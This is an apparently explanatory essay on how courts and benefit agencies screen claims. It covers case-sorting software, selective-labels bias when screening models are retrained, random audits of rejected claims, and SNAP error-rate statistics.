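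A judge may still have to approve what these officials decide, but approval can be a formality. An Ohio court administrator guessed that judges there adopt magistrates' decisions, with at most a small change, 99.9% of the time. An approval rate that high could mean that the magistrates are very good or that the judges aren't looking closely.

Many housing courts ration judges' time by encouraging landlords and tenants to settle. A commissioner calls each case, sends the two sides into the hallway to negotiate, and turns any agreement into a judgment. In some courts, a judge hears the case only if they fail to agree, and the trial may last minutes. A tenant can sign away a good defence without anyone at the court considering it.

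Standard forms also affect what judges learn about a case. They help people who don't know how to write a legal document, and they give courts better data. But a fact with no box on the form may never reach the judge. A confusing question can also do as much harm as the one on Brazil's maternity-pay application about leaving work.

### When only one side has a lawyer

Engstrom and colleagues argue that this kind of management can produce more accurate decisions than leaving the two sides to argue the case themselves. Judges traditionally rely on each side to expose the weaknesses in the other's case, which doesn't work if one side has no lawyer or never appears. In Los Angeles eviction cases in 2023, nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers and about 14% of tenants did, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). More than half the tenants never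 filed an answer, so a court employee with a checklist may be the only person who looks for faults in the landlord's papers.

The objections go back at least to 1982, when Supreme Court Justice Lewis Powell warned that bureaucratic courts would dispense "wholesale justice". People have a right to individual treatment, but these systems process cases in bulk. They also move decisions from judges to staff or software, often under internal rules that no legislature approved and the public had no chance to comment on.

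Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks. They want judges to remain responsible for outcomes, with systematic checks on the quality of decisions. Their argument is most convincing where the alternative is a judge who glances at unopposed papers and approves them. It is weaker where a tenant has come to court ready to explain a defence and staff steer the case away from a judge. That tenant would probably be better off with a lawyer or a longer hearing.

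### Software that sorts cases

Some courts have automated part of the sorting. In Johnson County, Kansas, families answer a short online questionnaire, and a tool uses their answers to recommend a track. Judges and lawyers don't see the answers, so that nobody feels prejudged. The tool doesn't reject anyone, but a family on the wrong track may get less of a judge's attention than it needs. Newer track systems can alert the court when a case no longer fits its track, so the court has a chance to catch some mistakes.

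Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing an AI clerk called Learned Hand. Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that attorneys in Riverside use it mainly to draft research memos for judges. The company says it tests the tool for accuracy and bias but has not published the results. The tool doesn't decide which cases a judge sees, but a busy judge could easily miss an argument that the memo leaves out.

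Brazil has gone further, partly because its litigation rate is among the highest in the world. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes courts there building their own generative AI under central rules. The rules ban some uses, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and require safeguards for others classed as high-risk.

Ferrari and colleagues also describe triage software available to courts generally, which can put urgent matters first, classify documents, or identify cases that raise the same legal issue. If a court applies one ruling to all the cases grouped under an issue, a mislabeled appeal is decided on an issue it didn't raise. Ranking by urgency does little harm if judges eventually reach every case, but if they don't, the ranking determines which cases they read.

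### Checking claims before a court grants them

Los Angeles is also testing software that looks for the opposite error. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment. Many of these creditors are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. In California they must show, among other things, that the defendant agreed to the debt, that they own it, and that they sued in time.

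Staff at Los Angeles Superior Court receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* that court attorneys have a few minutes to check roughly a dozen requirements for each request. A typical file in their sample ran to about 55 pages.

A newer version of the study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), audited 188 debt cases in which a California court had granted judgment. In 32% of them the papers needed correction before judgment, in 10% the court should have awarded less, and in 4% it should not have granted judgment at all. At a 4% error rate, a court that granted 10,000 of these judgments a year would wrongly grant about 400. The 4% estimate rests on only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could be much higher or lower, but the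 first version also found 4% in 100 randomly chosen cases.

The software, called the Default Assistant, searches each file for evidence on every requirement. It checks that the passages it quotes appear in the file, then marks the requirement as satisfied or not. An attorney can click through to the passages before deciding.

Worledge and colleagues tested the tool with 66 law students, who had ten minutes per case. Students with the tool were 5.6% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster, and the newer version reports similar gains. If a student ran out of time, the study counted the unfinished requirements as satisfied, so some of the improvement in accuracy may have come from speed. Court attorneys have more experience but less time, so the tool may help them more or less than it helped the students.

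This software is a safety check, and its mistakes are much less harmful than those of a gate. If it wrongly flags a sound request, an attorney spends a few minutes on it and the creditor waits. Attorneys can still find defects that the software misses, but only if they keep reading the requests it doesn't flag. Stanford Law School, whose researchers helped develop the tool, describes it as a way to augment human review, not replace it.

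Even a perfect version of the Default Assistant could find only the faults visible in the creditor's papers. It could not detect that the defendant had already paid, or that someone else had opened the account in the defendant's name. The court needs to hear from the defendant to learn that. The Stanford team is also running a randomised trial of clearer eviction notices with text-message reminders, which may lead more defendants to raise such defences. In August 2026 the team was still piloting the Default Assistant with the court.

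### Cases that never become law

Wrongly screening out a lawsuit can hurt people who aren't parties to it. When a judge decides an unsettled question of law and publishes the reasons, other people can rely on the decision and a higher court can correct it. A case that ends before a judge hears it produces no such decision.

Suppose a company charges 50,000 customers a $60 fee that may be illegal, and one of them sues. A screening system that ranks cases by the amount claimed would put this one near the bottom. But a ruling against the fee could be worth $3 million to the customers as a group, so the $60 claim alone doesn't show how much harm rejecting the case could do.

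The Robodebt scheme continued for about two years after the tribunal ruled against it, which shows what can happen when rulings are not published. If screening had stopped the claimants' appeals before a hearing, the tribunal would not have made those rulings at all.

Reviewing rejected cases later can't fully repair this loss. A reviewer can say whether a claim was valid when the law is settled. When it isn't, there is no answer until a court gives one, so reviewers can only predict what a court would have decided, and competent reviewers may disagree.

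The cost of reading files can also influence the law. Worledge and colleagues report that several judges at the court they studied were considering a stricter approach to hearsay (second-hand evidence) in debt cases, even though it would make manual review more expensive. A court that can barely check filings against its existing requirements has a strong reason not to add another.

Most lawsuits would never have set a precedent, because the parties settle or the legal question is an old one. Some would have set a bad one, especially if a person without a lawyer argued the case poorly. A court can't give every filing a full hearing in case it matters to others, but it could require staff to send a case to a judge whenever they can't find an existing ruling that settles it. Software that sorts cases by their resemblance to earlier ones could easily miss such cases, because it may match a new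 legal question to an old case with similar facts.

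## Screening models that learn only from the claims they admit

An agency that updates its screening model usually trains it on recent decisions, but adjudicators have decided only the claims that the previous model admitted. Each new model's training data therefore lacks decisions on the claims that the previous model screened out.

### The retraining loop

In each cycle, the model scores the incoming claims and the gate rejects those below a threshold. Adjudicators decide the rest, and the agency fits a new model to their decisions. That model then scores the next year's claims, many of which resemble claims that the old model rejected and adjudicators never decided.

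Suppose an agency trains a screening model on 20 old decisions from each of two regions, north and south. The agency admits claims from a region only if the model predicts that at least half of them are valid. Overall, 60% of northern claims and 40% of southern claims are valid, but by chance these rates are reversed in the old decisions. Each region sends 1,000 claims a year.

| | North | South |
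|---|---|---|
| True valid share | 60% | 40% |
| First estimate | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Claims admitted in the first year | 0 | 1,000 |
| Valid claims that adjudicators find | None | 400 |
| Estimate after retraining | 8 of 20 (40%) | 412 of 1,020 (40%) |

The agency wastes 600 hearings on invalid southern claims before retraining corrects the model's mistake about the south. The mistake about the north denies 600 people with valid claims a hearing every year, and retraining can't correct it because adjudicators never see a northern claim. The agency now screens out southern claims too, so the model's estimate for the south would stay at 40% even if a change in the law made most of those claims valid.

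If 60% of a region's claims are valid, a sample of 20 will still contain fewer than 10 valid claims about one time in eight. If the agency had 100 such regions, it would wrongly shut out about 13 of them. It would also overrate some weak regions, but it would soon discover those mistakes. The errors that survive retraining are therefore mostly wrongful rejections.

### Errors that persist, grow or shrink

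The error about the north stays the same size because the agency leaves rejected claims out of its training data. If the agency records them as invalid instead, the error can grow. Suppose 60% of a region's claims are valid, and the gate admits half of all the region's claims regardless of merit. If the agency records the other half as invalid, only 30% of the claims appear valid. If it then admits 30% of claims the next year and 18% the year after, the apparent share falls to 18% and then to 11%, although 60% of the claims are still valid.

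Medical researchers often make this assumption by counting patients who never had a test as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024) point out in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease, so a model trained on such records may recommend even fewer tests for women. The assumption also came last when Kozodoi compared ten ways of training a credit-scoring model on real loans. Treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter gave an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.798 for ignoring rejected applicants.

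An error can also shrink if some cases still get through. Suppose a prejudiced manager hires people from one group only when they seem exceptional. Those few will probably do unusually well, so a model trained on employees' performance will overrate the group and recommend more of its members than if the manager had been fair. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this bias reversal. It happens only if the manager used informative impressions that are not in the data. If the model instead uses the same hiring history to predict the manager's decisions, or counts everyone the manager turned away as a failure, it reproduces the manager's prejudice.

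The correction is often only partial. Kozodoi simulated 500 rounds of lending and retraining. The model trained on accepted applicants improved as loans accumulated, but it never performed as well as a model trained on every applicant's outcomes. The lender would not have noticed this from its own records. When the model was tested on past borrowers, only 1.4% of the loans it picked seemed to go bad, but on a representative set of applicants the figure was about 21%.

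### When claimants respond to the gate

Real applicants adapt to the gate, unlike the applicants in these examples. If claims with a doctor's letter are admitted more often, more people will get a letter, whether or not their claims are valid. Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the population it describes.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study what happens when applicants adapt and some outcomes are missing. In each round, an institution publishes a model and applicants respond to it. The institution sees every application but learns the outcomes only of applicants who score above a threshold. It then retrains the model for the next round.

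Earlier research showed that if the institution learns every outcome and people respond mildly enough, retraining eventually settles on a stable model, one that best fits the population its own use creates. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that this guarantee can fail when the institution retrains only on accepted applicants. The new model can be as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows, even if nobody changes their behaviour.

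Their proof uses two types of applicant, who make up 90% and 10% of the population. Every applicant of either type would repay a loan. A model fitted to everyone would give both types the same score and accept them all. But if the first model slightly favours the small group, the lender sees only that group's repayments, and retraining raises that group's score as high as the model permits. The example is artificial, since this model can never rank the large group above the small one. It proves that retraining on accepted cases is unsafe in general, but not that real systems usually fail this badly.

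Their remedy is to use the rejected applications without pretending to know the answers. For each rejected applicant, the institution sets a range for the chance of a good outcome and trains the model against the worst case in that range. In the long run, the model then stays within a fixed distance of the stable one:

distance ≤ κ ÷ (1 − η)

Here κ is the largest difference that one round of retraining can produce between the cautious model and a model trained on every outcome. This difference tends to be smaller when the gate rejects fewer people or the ranges are narrower. The other quantity, η, measures how strongly people's responses to one model affect the next. If κ is 0.1, the limit is 0.2 when η is 0.5 and 1.0 when η is 0.9.

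The result holds only if η is below 1, the ranges contain the true chances, and the training objective is smooth with a single clear minimum. Even then, the model may keep moving near the stable model without settling.

The ranges can start at 0 to 1 and narrow if applicants with similar records have similar chances. The institution needs to know how quickly those chances can change from one kind of applicant to another, which it can't learn from accepted cases alone. An expert might supply a safe limit on that change, or the institution could accept some applicants at random.

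Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants a round for 400 rounds. It came closer to the stable model than any alternative that lacked full outcomes. Training on three rounds of accepted applicants instead of one barely helped, because the extra rounds also left out rejected applicants. In the main tests, the researchers gave the method the correct limit on how quickly chances can change. When they instead estimated the limit from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants, their estimate was nearly twice the true value, but the model's average loss (its prediction error) rose by only 0.001. This is encouraging for using small experiments to estimate the limit, though real claimants may respond in less orderly ways.

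### Why admit a claim that is probably invalid?

Computer scientists study one-sided feedback as a problem called apple tasting. A learner receives apples one at a time and must taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it.

Suppose claims come in many kinds and exactly one kind is invalid. A screening model that starts by admitting everything will identify the invalid kind after one mistake. If instead exactly one kind is valid, a model that rejects everything will never find it, and searching for it means admitting many invalid claims.

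Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, studied problems in which some rule would classify every case correctly but the learner doesn't know which. They proved that as cases accumulate, the lowest achievable number of mistakes either stays constant, grows with the square root of the number of cases, or grows in proportion to it. Square-root growth would not occur if the learner found out the answer after every decision.

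A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose an agency will handle T claims and admits a random share p of those it expects to be invalid. It wastes at most pT hearings. Suppose also that the model has M blind spots, and that the agency fixes each one as soon as it admits a valid claim that falls in it. On average, about 1/p valid claims arrive in each blind spot before the agency admits one, so it wrongly rejects about M/p valid claims in total.

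mistakes ≈ pT + M/p

This total is smallest when p = √(M/T), where it equals 2√(MT). With 10,000 claims and four blind spots, the agency should admit 2% of the claims it expects to be invalid, and will make about 400 mistakes. With a million claims and the same four blind spots, it should admit 0.2%, and will make about 4,000 mistakes. The larger agency admits more of these claims in total, but its error rate is a tenth as high. In 2000, Helmbold and colleagues proved a limit on mistakes that contains the same square-root term.

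The number of future claims also determines whether a group is worth testing. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 10% chance that 80% of a group's claims are valid, and a 90% chance that only 20% are. Count each valid claim it hears as a gain of 1 and each invalid one as a loss of 1. Testing 20 claims loses 9.6 on average, and will almost always reveal which possibility is true. If 80% of the group's claims are valid, each later claim gains 0.6 on average. There is a 10% chance of this, so before the test each later claim adds an expected 0.06. The test is therefore worth doing only if more than 160 claims will follow it.

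*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) derives the best policy for a group of people whom the decision-maker cannot tell apart. If future cases count for less than present ones, the best policy is a threshold that starts lenient and becomes stricter as results accumulate. In one example, each case counts 1% less than the one before, so a case 69 places later counts half as much. The policy does not need to accept people at random, but if early results are bad enough, the decision-maker stops accepting the group for good. If cases continue forever and all count equally, the best policy always leaves some chance of acceptance, however bad the results so far. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) finds that with several distinguishable groups, it is best to run such a policy separately for each.

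The policy that discounts the future can permanently shut out a good group after a run of bad luck. It still counts as optimal because Wei sets the loss from rejection at zero, calling it "unknowable". That is reasonable for a loan nobody made, but an adjudicator could determine whether most rejected claims were valid. An agency could therefore count wrongful rejections as losses, which would lead it to keep testing for longer.

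An agency with a backlog can also choose the order in which it examines claims. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, compare this to a company deciding whom to interview. They found that in some problems this freedom keeps the number of mistakes constant or limits its growth to at most the logarithm of the number of cases. But if no available rule fits every case, as is likely with real claims, then in the worst case the learner's extra mistakes compared with the best rule still grow at least roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

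### Lenders and employers that looked further

Approving loan applicants at random can be expensive. Of 1,967 small loans that the financial technology company Monedo approved at random, 66% went bad, according to Kozodoi, compared with 39% of its ordinary loans. At the ordinary rate, about 530 fewer of them would have gone bad.

A South African lender limited the risk by leaving out the weakest applicants. Its trial covered 787 people whom it had rejected under its usual rules but whom a loan officer did not consider egregiously uncreditworthy, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa*. Staff reconsidered a random portion of them. Karlan and Zinman (2007) found in *Expanding Credit Access* that those who received loans had higher employment and less hunger and poverty. J-PAL reports that the loans were profitable, though substantially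 less so than loans to more creditworthy people, and that borrowers felt more stress. The lender's usual rules had therefore been too strict for applicants near the cutoff, but the trial did not test whether they were too strict for the applicants it left out.

The evidence from hiring is a simulation based on one large American company's records. According to MIT Sloan, the records cover nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months, and the company rejected about 95% of them after reading the résumé. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compares the company's recruiters with two models. One chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other also gave credit for uncertainty, so between two applicants with the same predicted chance, it chose the one with the less certain prediction.

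| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary prediction model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model's hiring success rate was about five percentage points lower than the ordinary model's, but still far higher than the recruiters'. It also selected nearly six times as large a share of Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews as the ordinary model did, although it had no diversity target.

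These hiring rates are estimates, since nobody knows how most of the models' choices would have done in an interview. Li and colleagues inferred the missing results from similar applicants whom the company did interview. Those inferences would be misleading if recruiters had picked people for good reasons that the data left out. The researchers checked this using the random assignment of applications to strict and lenient recruiters, much as the bail studies used judges. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters were not selecting well on information missing from the data. The models also could not learn from anyone the company had declined to interview, so a live trial might give different results.

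### The ethics of a lottery

Admitting people at random treats similar claims differently for reasons unrelated to merit, usually without asking the people involved. Some experiments could also hurt them. A borrower who can't repay may end up worse off, and the South African loans were in a market with interest rates of about 200% a year. If a court released defendants at random, some of the harm would fall on crime victims who had no say.

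But a fixed gate also subjects people to an untested decision. The agency in the first example rejects 1,000 northern claims a year because of 20 old files, and it didn't ask those claimants for consent either. A lottery would at least produce evidence that the agency could use to correct the mistake. Still, not every experiment is acceptable. An agency with good evidence that a group of cases is dangerous would learn much less from admitting them, and would be more responsible if something went wrong.

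For most claims the stakes are lower, because admission leads only to a hearing. The claimant has asked for one, and the adjudicator can still refuse a bad claim. The main drawback is that hearings take staff time, which other claimants also need. If an agency can hold 4,000 hearings and sets aside 80 for a lottery, 80 people who would otherwise have narrowly qualified lose their places. Extra hearings would avoid that, but the agency would have to pay for them. Some admissions also harm other people. A child-protection investigation can be traumatic for a family, and a person facing a weak lawsuit may have to hire a lawyer.

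An agency that holds a lottery should record each claim's chance of admission so that it can weight the results correctly. With those records, the agency could also measure its error rate even if it never retrained the model.

### What adjudicators come to expect

Retraining treats adjudicators' decisions as correct, but a gate might influence those decisions too. People who see only screened claims might misjudge the rest. In the earlier example of two agencies with identical records, adjudicators at both found 75% of the claims they read to be valid, but 31% of all claims were valid at one agency and 42% at the other. An adjudicator who had seen only screened claims might think that 75% of all claims were valid, and might also assume that the gate rarely rejected a good one.

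This could make adjudicators either stricter or more lenient. If the agency loosened its gate and the share of valid claims in their files fell to 60%, they might conclude that claimants had become less honest and start refusing borderline claims. They might instead assume the gate had removed the worst claims and approve weak ones too easily.

Hiring offers a suggestive but partial parallel. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that employers can keep misjudging the quality of minority applicants. A firm that seldom hires from a group gets little evidence that would correct its view of them. But recruiters' beliefs affect whom they meet, while adjudicators usually don't control which claims reach them.

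An agency could test the hypothesis by randomly assigning some adjudicators to read only screened claims for several months and others to read an unmarked mixture of screened and randomly admitted claims. Both groups would then decide the same test files. If the first group made more mistakes, the agency would have to correct its training data as well as its screening model, because a new model fitted to those decisions would repeat the adjudicators' mistakes.

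## Reviewing a random sample of rejected claims

Without changing its gate, an agency can estimate how many valid claims the gate rejects. It picks some of the rejected claims at random and has an adjudicator fully review each one. These claims form an audit sample, and a few hundred are usually enough to replace the very wide ranges in the earlier examples with a useful estimate.

### What 400 reviews can show

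Suppose the example agency draws 400 of its 6,000 rejected claims at random, and adjudicators find that 80 of them were valid. The best estimate is that 20% of all the rejected claims were valid, or 1,200. A different 400 would have given a slightly different answer. If p is the share found valid and n is the number of reviews, the usual margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.04

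With the factor 1.96, about 95 of every 100 such samples give a range that contains the true figure. Here the range is 16% to 24%, or 960 to 1,440 wrongful rejections, which puts recall between 68% and 76%. Without the sample, recall could have been anywhere from 33% to 100%. The agency's adjudicators already read 4,000 admitted claims a year, so the audit increases their reading by a tenth.

The margin of error depends on the number of reviews and very little on the number of rejected claims. An agency that had rejected six million claims would also get a margin of about 4 points from 400 reviews. Sampling saves small agencies less work, since one that rejected only 600 claims would still need about 235 reviews for the same margin. When the number of rejected claims is large, halving the margin takes roughly four times as many reviews.

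If adjudicators review 300 rejected claims and find none valid, the true share of valid claims could still be above zero. When 1% of rejected claims are valid, the chance of drawing 300 invalid ones in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The agency can therefore be about 95% confident that the share is below 1%. When reviewers find no valid claims, dividing 3 by the number of reviews approximates this upper limit, so finding none in 40 reviews rules out only shares above about 7%. The number of people affected also depends on how many claims the agency rejects, since 1% would be 60 people at the example agency and 60,000 at an agency with six million rejections.

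Reviewers also make mistakes, which distort the estimated share of valid claims most when wrongful rejections are rare. Suppose 1% of rejected claims are valid, and reviewers mistakenly approve 3% of the invalid ones. The estimate will then be about 4%. Having a second reviewer independently read every claim the first one approved would remove most of this error.

Reviewers can also miss valid claims if they read only the file that the gate had. That kind of audit measures whether the gate followed its rules. Adding phone calls and requests for documents costs more per claim, but it lets the audit measure wrongful rejections as defined here.

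### Sampling some claims more heavily

A simple random sample can include too few of the claims an agency cares about most. In the earlier example, 400 of the 6,000 rejected claims were well documented and 5,600 were poorly documented. A random sample of 400 would include only about 27 of the well-documented claims. The agency might instead review 200 from each group. Suppose 180 of the 200 well-documented claims are valid, and 30 of the 200 poorly documented ones.

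| | Well documented | Poorly documented |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 400 | 5,600 |
| Reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of review | 1 in 2 | 1 in 28 |
| Found valid | 180 | 30 |
| Estimated valid | 180 × 2 = 360 | 30 × 28 = 840 |

More than half of the reviewed claims were valid (210 of 400), but this overstates the rate of wrongful rejection because the agency deliberately oversampled well-documented claims. Weighting each claim by one divided by its chance of review gives 360 + 840 = 1,200 wrongful rejections, or 20%. The margin of error for the well-documented group shrinks from about 11 points to 3. The overall margin grows slightly, from about 4 points to 4.5, because the agency reviewed fewer of the poorly documented claims, which make up most of the rejections.

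Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses the same weighting, as Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PINSIEVE*, explain. Simple software first deals with the easy posts. A model that can interpret both pictures and text then scores the doubtful ones for low quality. Posts above a threshold go to human reviewers, and the rest pass without anyone reading them, apart from an audit sample. In the terms used here, the unread posts are the rejected claims. The system records each post's chance of review, q, and estimates the share of low-quality posts that it missed:

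miss rate = (sum of 1/q for low-quality posts found among those passed) ÷ (sum of 1/q for all low-quality posts found)

The miss rate is 100% minus recall. For the example agency, the 3,000 valid claims that the gate admitted each have a weight of 1, because adjudicators read all of them. The miss rate is 1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 3,000), or 29%.

Pinterest's estimated miss rate for the doubtful posts was 13.2%, slightly lower than with its previous system, while the share of posts passing without review rose from 20.5% to 42.0%. Without an audit, Pinterest would have known how much reviewing it had saved but not whether it was missing more bad posts.

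Large weights make an estimate unstable. In the example agency's audit, finding one more valid claim in the poorly documented group adds 28 to the estimated total. Gao and colleagues cap extreme weights, which is common practice, and check the result against unweighted figures. But a cap can hide errors among the claims that reviewers seldom check. If the agency capped its weights at 10, it would estimate 660 wrongful rejections instead of 1,200, and its miss rate would appear to be 18%. The agency would do better to avoid giving any claim a very small chance of review.

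### Audits of unemployment and food-aid refusals

The US Department of Labor has reviewed samples of refused unemployment claims for decades. Its Denied Claims Accuracy programme covers refusals based on past earnings, the reason for leaving a job, and other conditions such as looking for work. Agarwal and colleagues note that since 2001 the programme has kept records linking reviewers' findings to the outcomes of appeals. Researchers can use such records to check whether reviewers and appeal judges agree about the same refusal. Magesh and colleagues add that federal and state teams audit random unemployment decisions every quarter, examining how the law was applied and whether the reasoning was adequate.

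The other large American example is SNAP, the food-aid programme once known as food stamps. Each month, states review a random sample of households receiving benefits and a separate sample of households they have refused, suspended or cut off. Federal staff then review some of these cases again, and the official error rates come from their findings, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees the programme.

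The official error rate for refusals, the Case and Procedural Error Rate, rose from 23% in fiscal 2016 to 44.5% in fiscal 2023, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. It was 43.8% in fiscal 2024, according to the Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger advocacy group (FRAC, 2026).

#### Where the 44% figure comes from

Magesh and colleagues write that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, citing the federal page on these rates. The page does give 44% for fiscal 2022, but the USDA Food and Nutrition Service counts a case as an error if anything went wrong with the decision, the notice to the household, the timing or the procedure. The 44% therefore includes correct denials, such as when a family earns too much to qualify but the letter refusing them is confusing.

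The breakdown for fiscal 2023 separates these faults, and one case can have several:

| Fault | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The decision was inaccurate | 17% |
| The notice contained inaccurate information | 18% |
| The notice was vague or hard to understand | 15% |
| The state acted too late or too early | 16% |
| The notice was late or never sent | 11% |

About one in six refusals and terminations was therefore wrong, rather than almost one in two. That is still a lot of households, and the procedural faults can also do harm, because a family that never receives a notice may lose its chance to send a missing document.

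Even the 17% only approximates the share of wrongful rejections. It may be too low because, as FRAC points out, when an applicant can't get through to a caseworker for the required interview, the state records a proper refusal for failing to complete it. Many of those applicants may be eligible. The figure may also be too high, since it may include households that the state refused for the wrong reason but could have refused for a right one.

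FRAC misreads the 2024 rates when it writes that in 14 states with rates above 50%, more than half of eligible applicants and participants were wrongly denied or cut off. It counts faulty letters as wrongful denials, and it also confuses a share of refusals with a share of eligible people. Suppose a state approves 900 eligible households and turns down 100 others, 60 of them wrongly. Then 60% of its refusals are wrong, but it has turned away only 60 of 960 eligible households, or about 6%.

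#### New Mexico's refusals

In fiscal 2025, New Mexico's reviewers found faults in 139 of 811 SNAP refusals and closures, or 17.1%, according to New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* (2026). The state's target was 1%. Staff had sent 15 notices to the wrong address. In three cases they had refused or ended benefits over missing documents that the state already had.

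Only about 75 of the faults concerned something other than notices or the handling of applications, so perhaps 9% of the refusals and closures were wrong in substance. Reviewers also dropped 40 of the 851 cases in the original sample. If all 40 were faulty, the overall fault rate would be 21%. Even a random sample can therefore have a small selective-labels problem.

New Mexico's official rate a year earlier was 53.6%, according to *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, a copy of the federal table from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS). The state may have improved a great deal in a year, but the 17.1% comes from its own reviewers and the 53.6% from federal ones, who may be stricter. Crediting the state with the whole difference would be rash until federal staff have checked the 2025 cases.

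### When only one kind of error costs money

SNAP has a separate payment error rate, which measures how much states overpay and underpay. The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, according to USDA (2026). It includes benefits paid to ineligible households but leaves out eligible households that got nothing. FRAC points out that a state refusing every applicant would have a payment error rate of zero.

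For more than 50 years, the federal government paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, according to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026). Under a 2025 law, a state with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay between 5% and 15% of the cost, in most cases from October 2027. A state that distributes $1 billion a year could owe up to $150 million. The 2025 error rates are the first that can determine a state's share. APHSA (2026), which represents state human-services agencies, calculates that ten states are below the threshold, seven have rates high enough to qualify for a delay, and the other 36 (the count includes some territories) may have to start paying in fiscal 2028.

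States face no such bill for wrongful refusals. Those with above-average rates must submit a plan to improve, and the federal government paid bonuses to states that did well until Congress abolished them in 2018. A caseworker who is unsure about a family's income now risks costing the state money by approving the claim, but not by refusing it. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that supports anti-poverty programmes, reports that some states have tried to reduce payment errors partly by making it harder for eligible families to get benefits (CBPP, 2026).

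FRAC links this pressure to steep falls in participation, including a 50% drop in Arizona between January 2025 and February 2026. We can't tell from a falling caseload how many of the missing households were eligible. The audit of refusals could help, but it will miss anyone who gave up before applying. The error rate for refusals had also already risen from 23% to 38% by fiscal 2018, while the bonuses still existed, which complicates FRAC's argument about them.

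American disability benefits have a similar imbalance. Section 221(c) of the Social Security Act requires federal staff to review, before payments begin, at least half of the disability insurance awards that state examiners make to new applicants. It sets no minimum for refusals. There is some reason for the difference, since refused applicants can appeal but taxpayers can't appeal a wrongful award. But as the insurance figures showed, the right to appeal is a poor substitute for review when few people appeal.

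### Why measuring errors need not reduce them

The best evidence on whether quality reviews improve decisions comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits. For years, the Board randomly selected 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a separate team. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), Daniel Ho, Cassandra Handan-Nader, David Ames and David Marcus treated this random selection as an experiment and compared what later happened to reviewed and unreviewed cases. According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary, review had no appreciable effect on remands, in which a higher court sends a case back for a new decision.

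This result is discouraging, because the reviewers saw the drafts early enough to correct them. Ho and colleagues blamed the programme's design. The Board also used the reviews to calculate its official accuracy rate, so a reviewer who flagged more errors made the Board look worse. An agency that wants to measure its errors honestly and improve its decisions should probably not make its reviewers responsible for reaching an accuracy target.

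Reviewing a sample also does little for the claims outside it. If the example agency reopens only the 80 valid claims it found, the other 1,120 or so claimants get nothing. To help them, the agency has to find out why the gate rejected the 80 and then search for similar cases. In Brazil, a few hundred randomly chosen refusals of maternity pay would probably have shown the same misread question again and again. The institute could then have rewritten the question and reopened the claims of everyone who had answered "no".

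Some organisations do look for causes. Gao and colleagues sort the bad posts that Pinterest's audit finds by the reason the system missed them, such as a badly calibrated score, a misread image or an ambiguous policy. New Mexico sends each error to the office that made it, and the county director must reply within ten days. Such replies may not change anything. SNAP agencies reviewed refusals every month from 2016 to 2019, but the national error rate was higher at the end than at the start.

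### Sampling what lawyers discard

Lawyers routinely use a version of the audit sample. A company in a lawsuit may have to search millions of emails and hand over the relevant ones. Software ranks the emails by likely relevance, and lawyers read from the top until relevant ones become rare. They then read a random sample of the pile they are about to discard. The relevant share of that pile is called elusion, and checking it is called an elusion test. For the example agency, elusion is the 20% of rejected claims that were valid.

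A low elusion rate can be misleading if the discarded pile is large. Suppose lawyers discard 90,000 documents, and a sample suggests that 1% of them are relevant, or about 900. If the lawyers had found 4,000 relevant documents, their recall is 4,000 ÷ 4,900, or 82%. If they had found only 300, it is 300 ÷ 1,200, or 25%. An agency that reports that 99% of its rejections were correct should also publish its recall, because it could still be rejecting most of the valid claims.

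The same test suits any ranked queue that staff don't finish. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool on an academic jobs platform that suggests an order for reading CVs and never rejects anyone. In a test on 300 artificial CVs, a committee following the tool's order would have found 95% of the suitable candidates after reading 49% of the CVs, compared with 95% of the CVs in an arbitrary order.

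A real committee that stopped halfway would have no answer key to check whether it had reached 95%. It could estimate how many suitable candidates remained by reading a random sample of the unread CVs before stopping.

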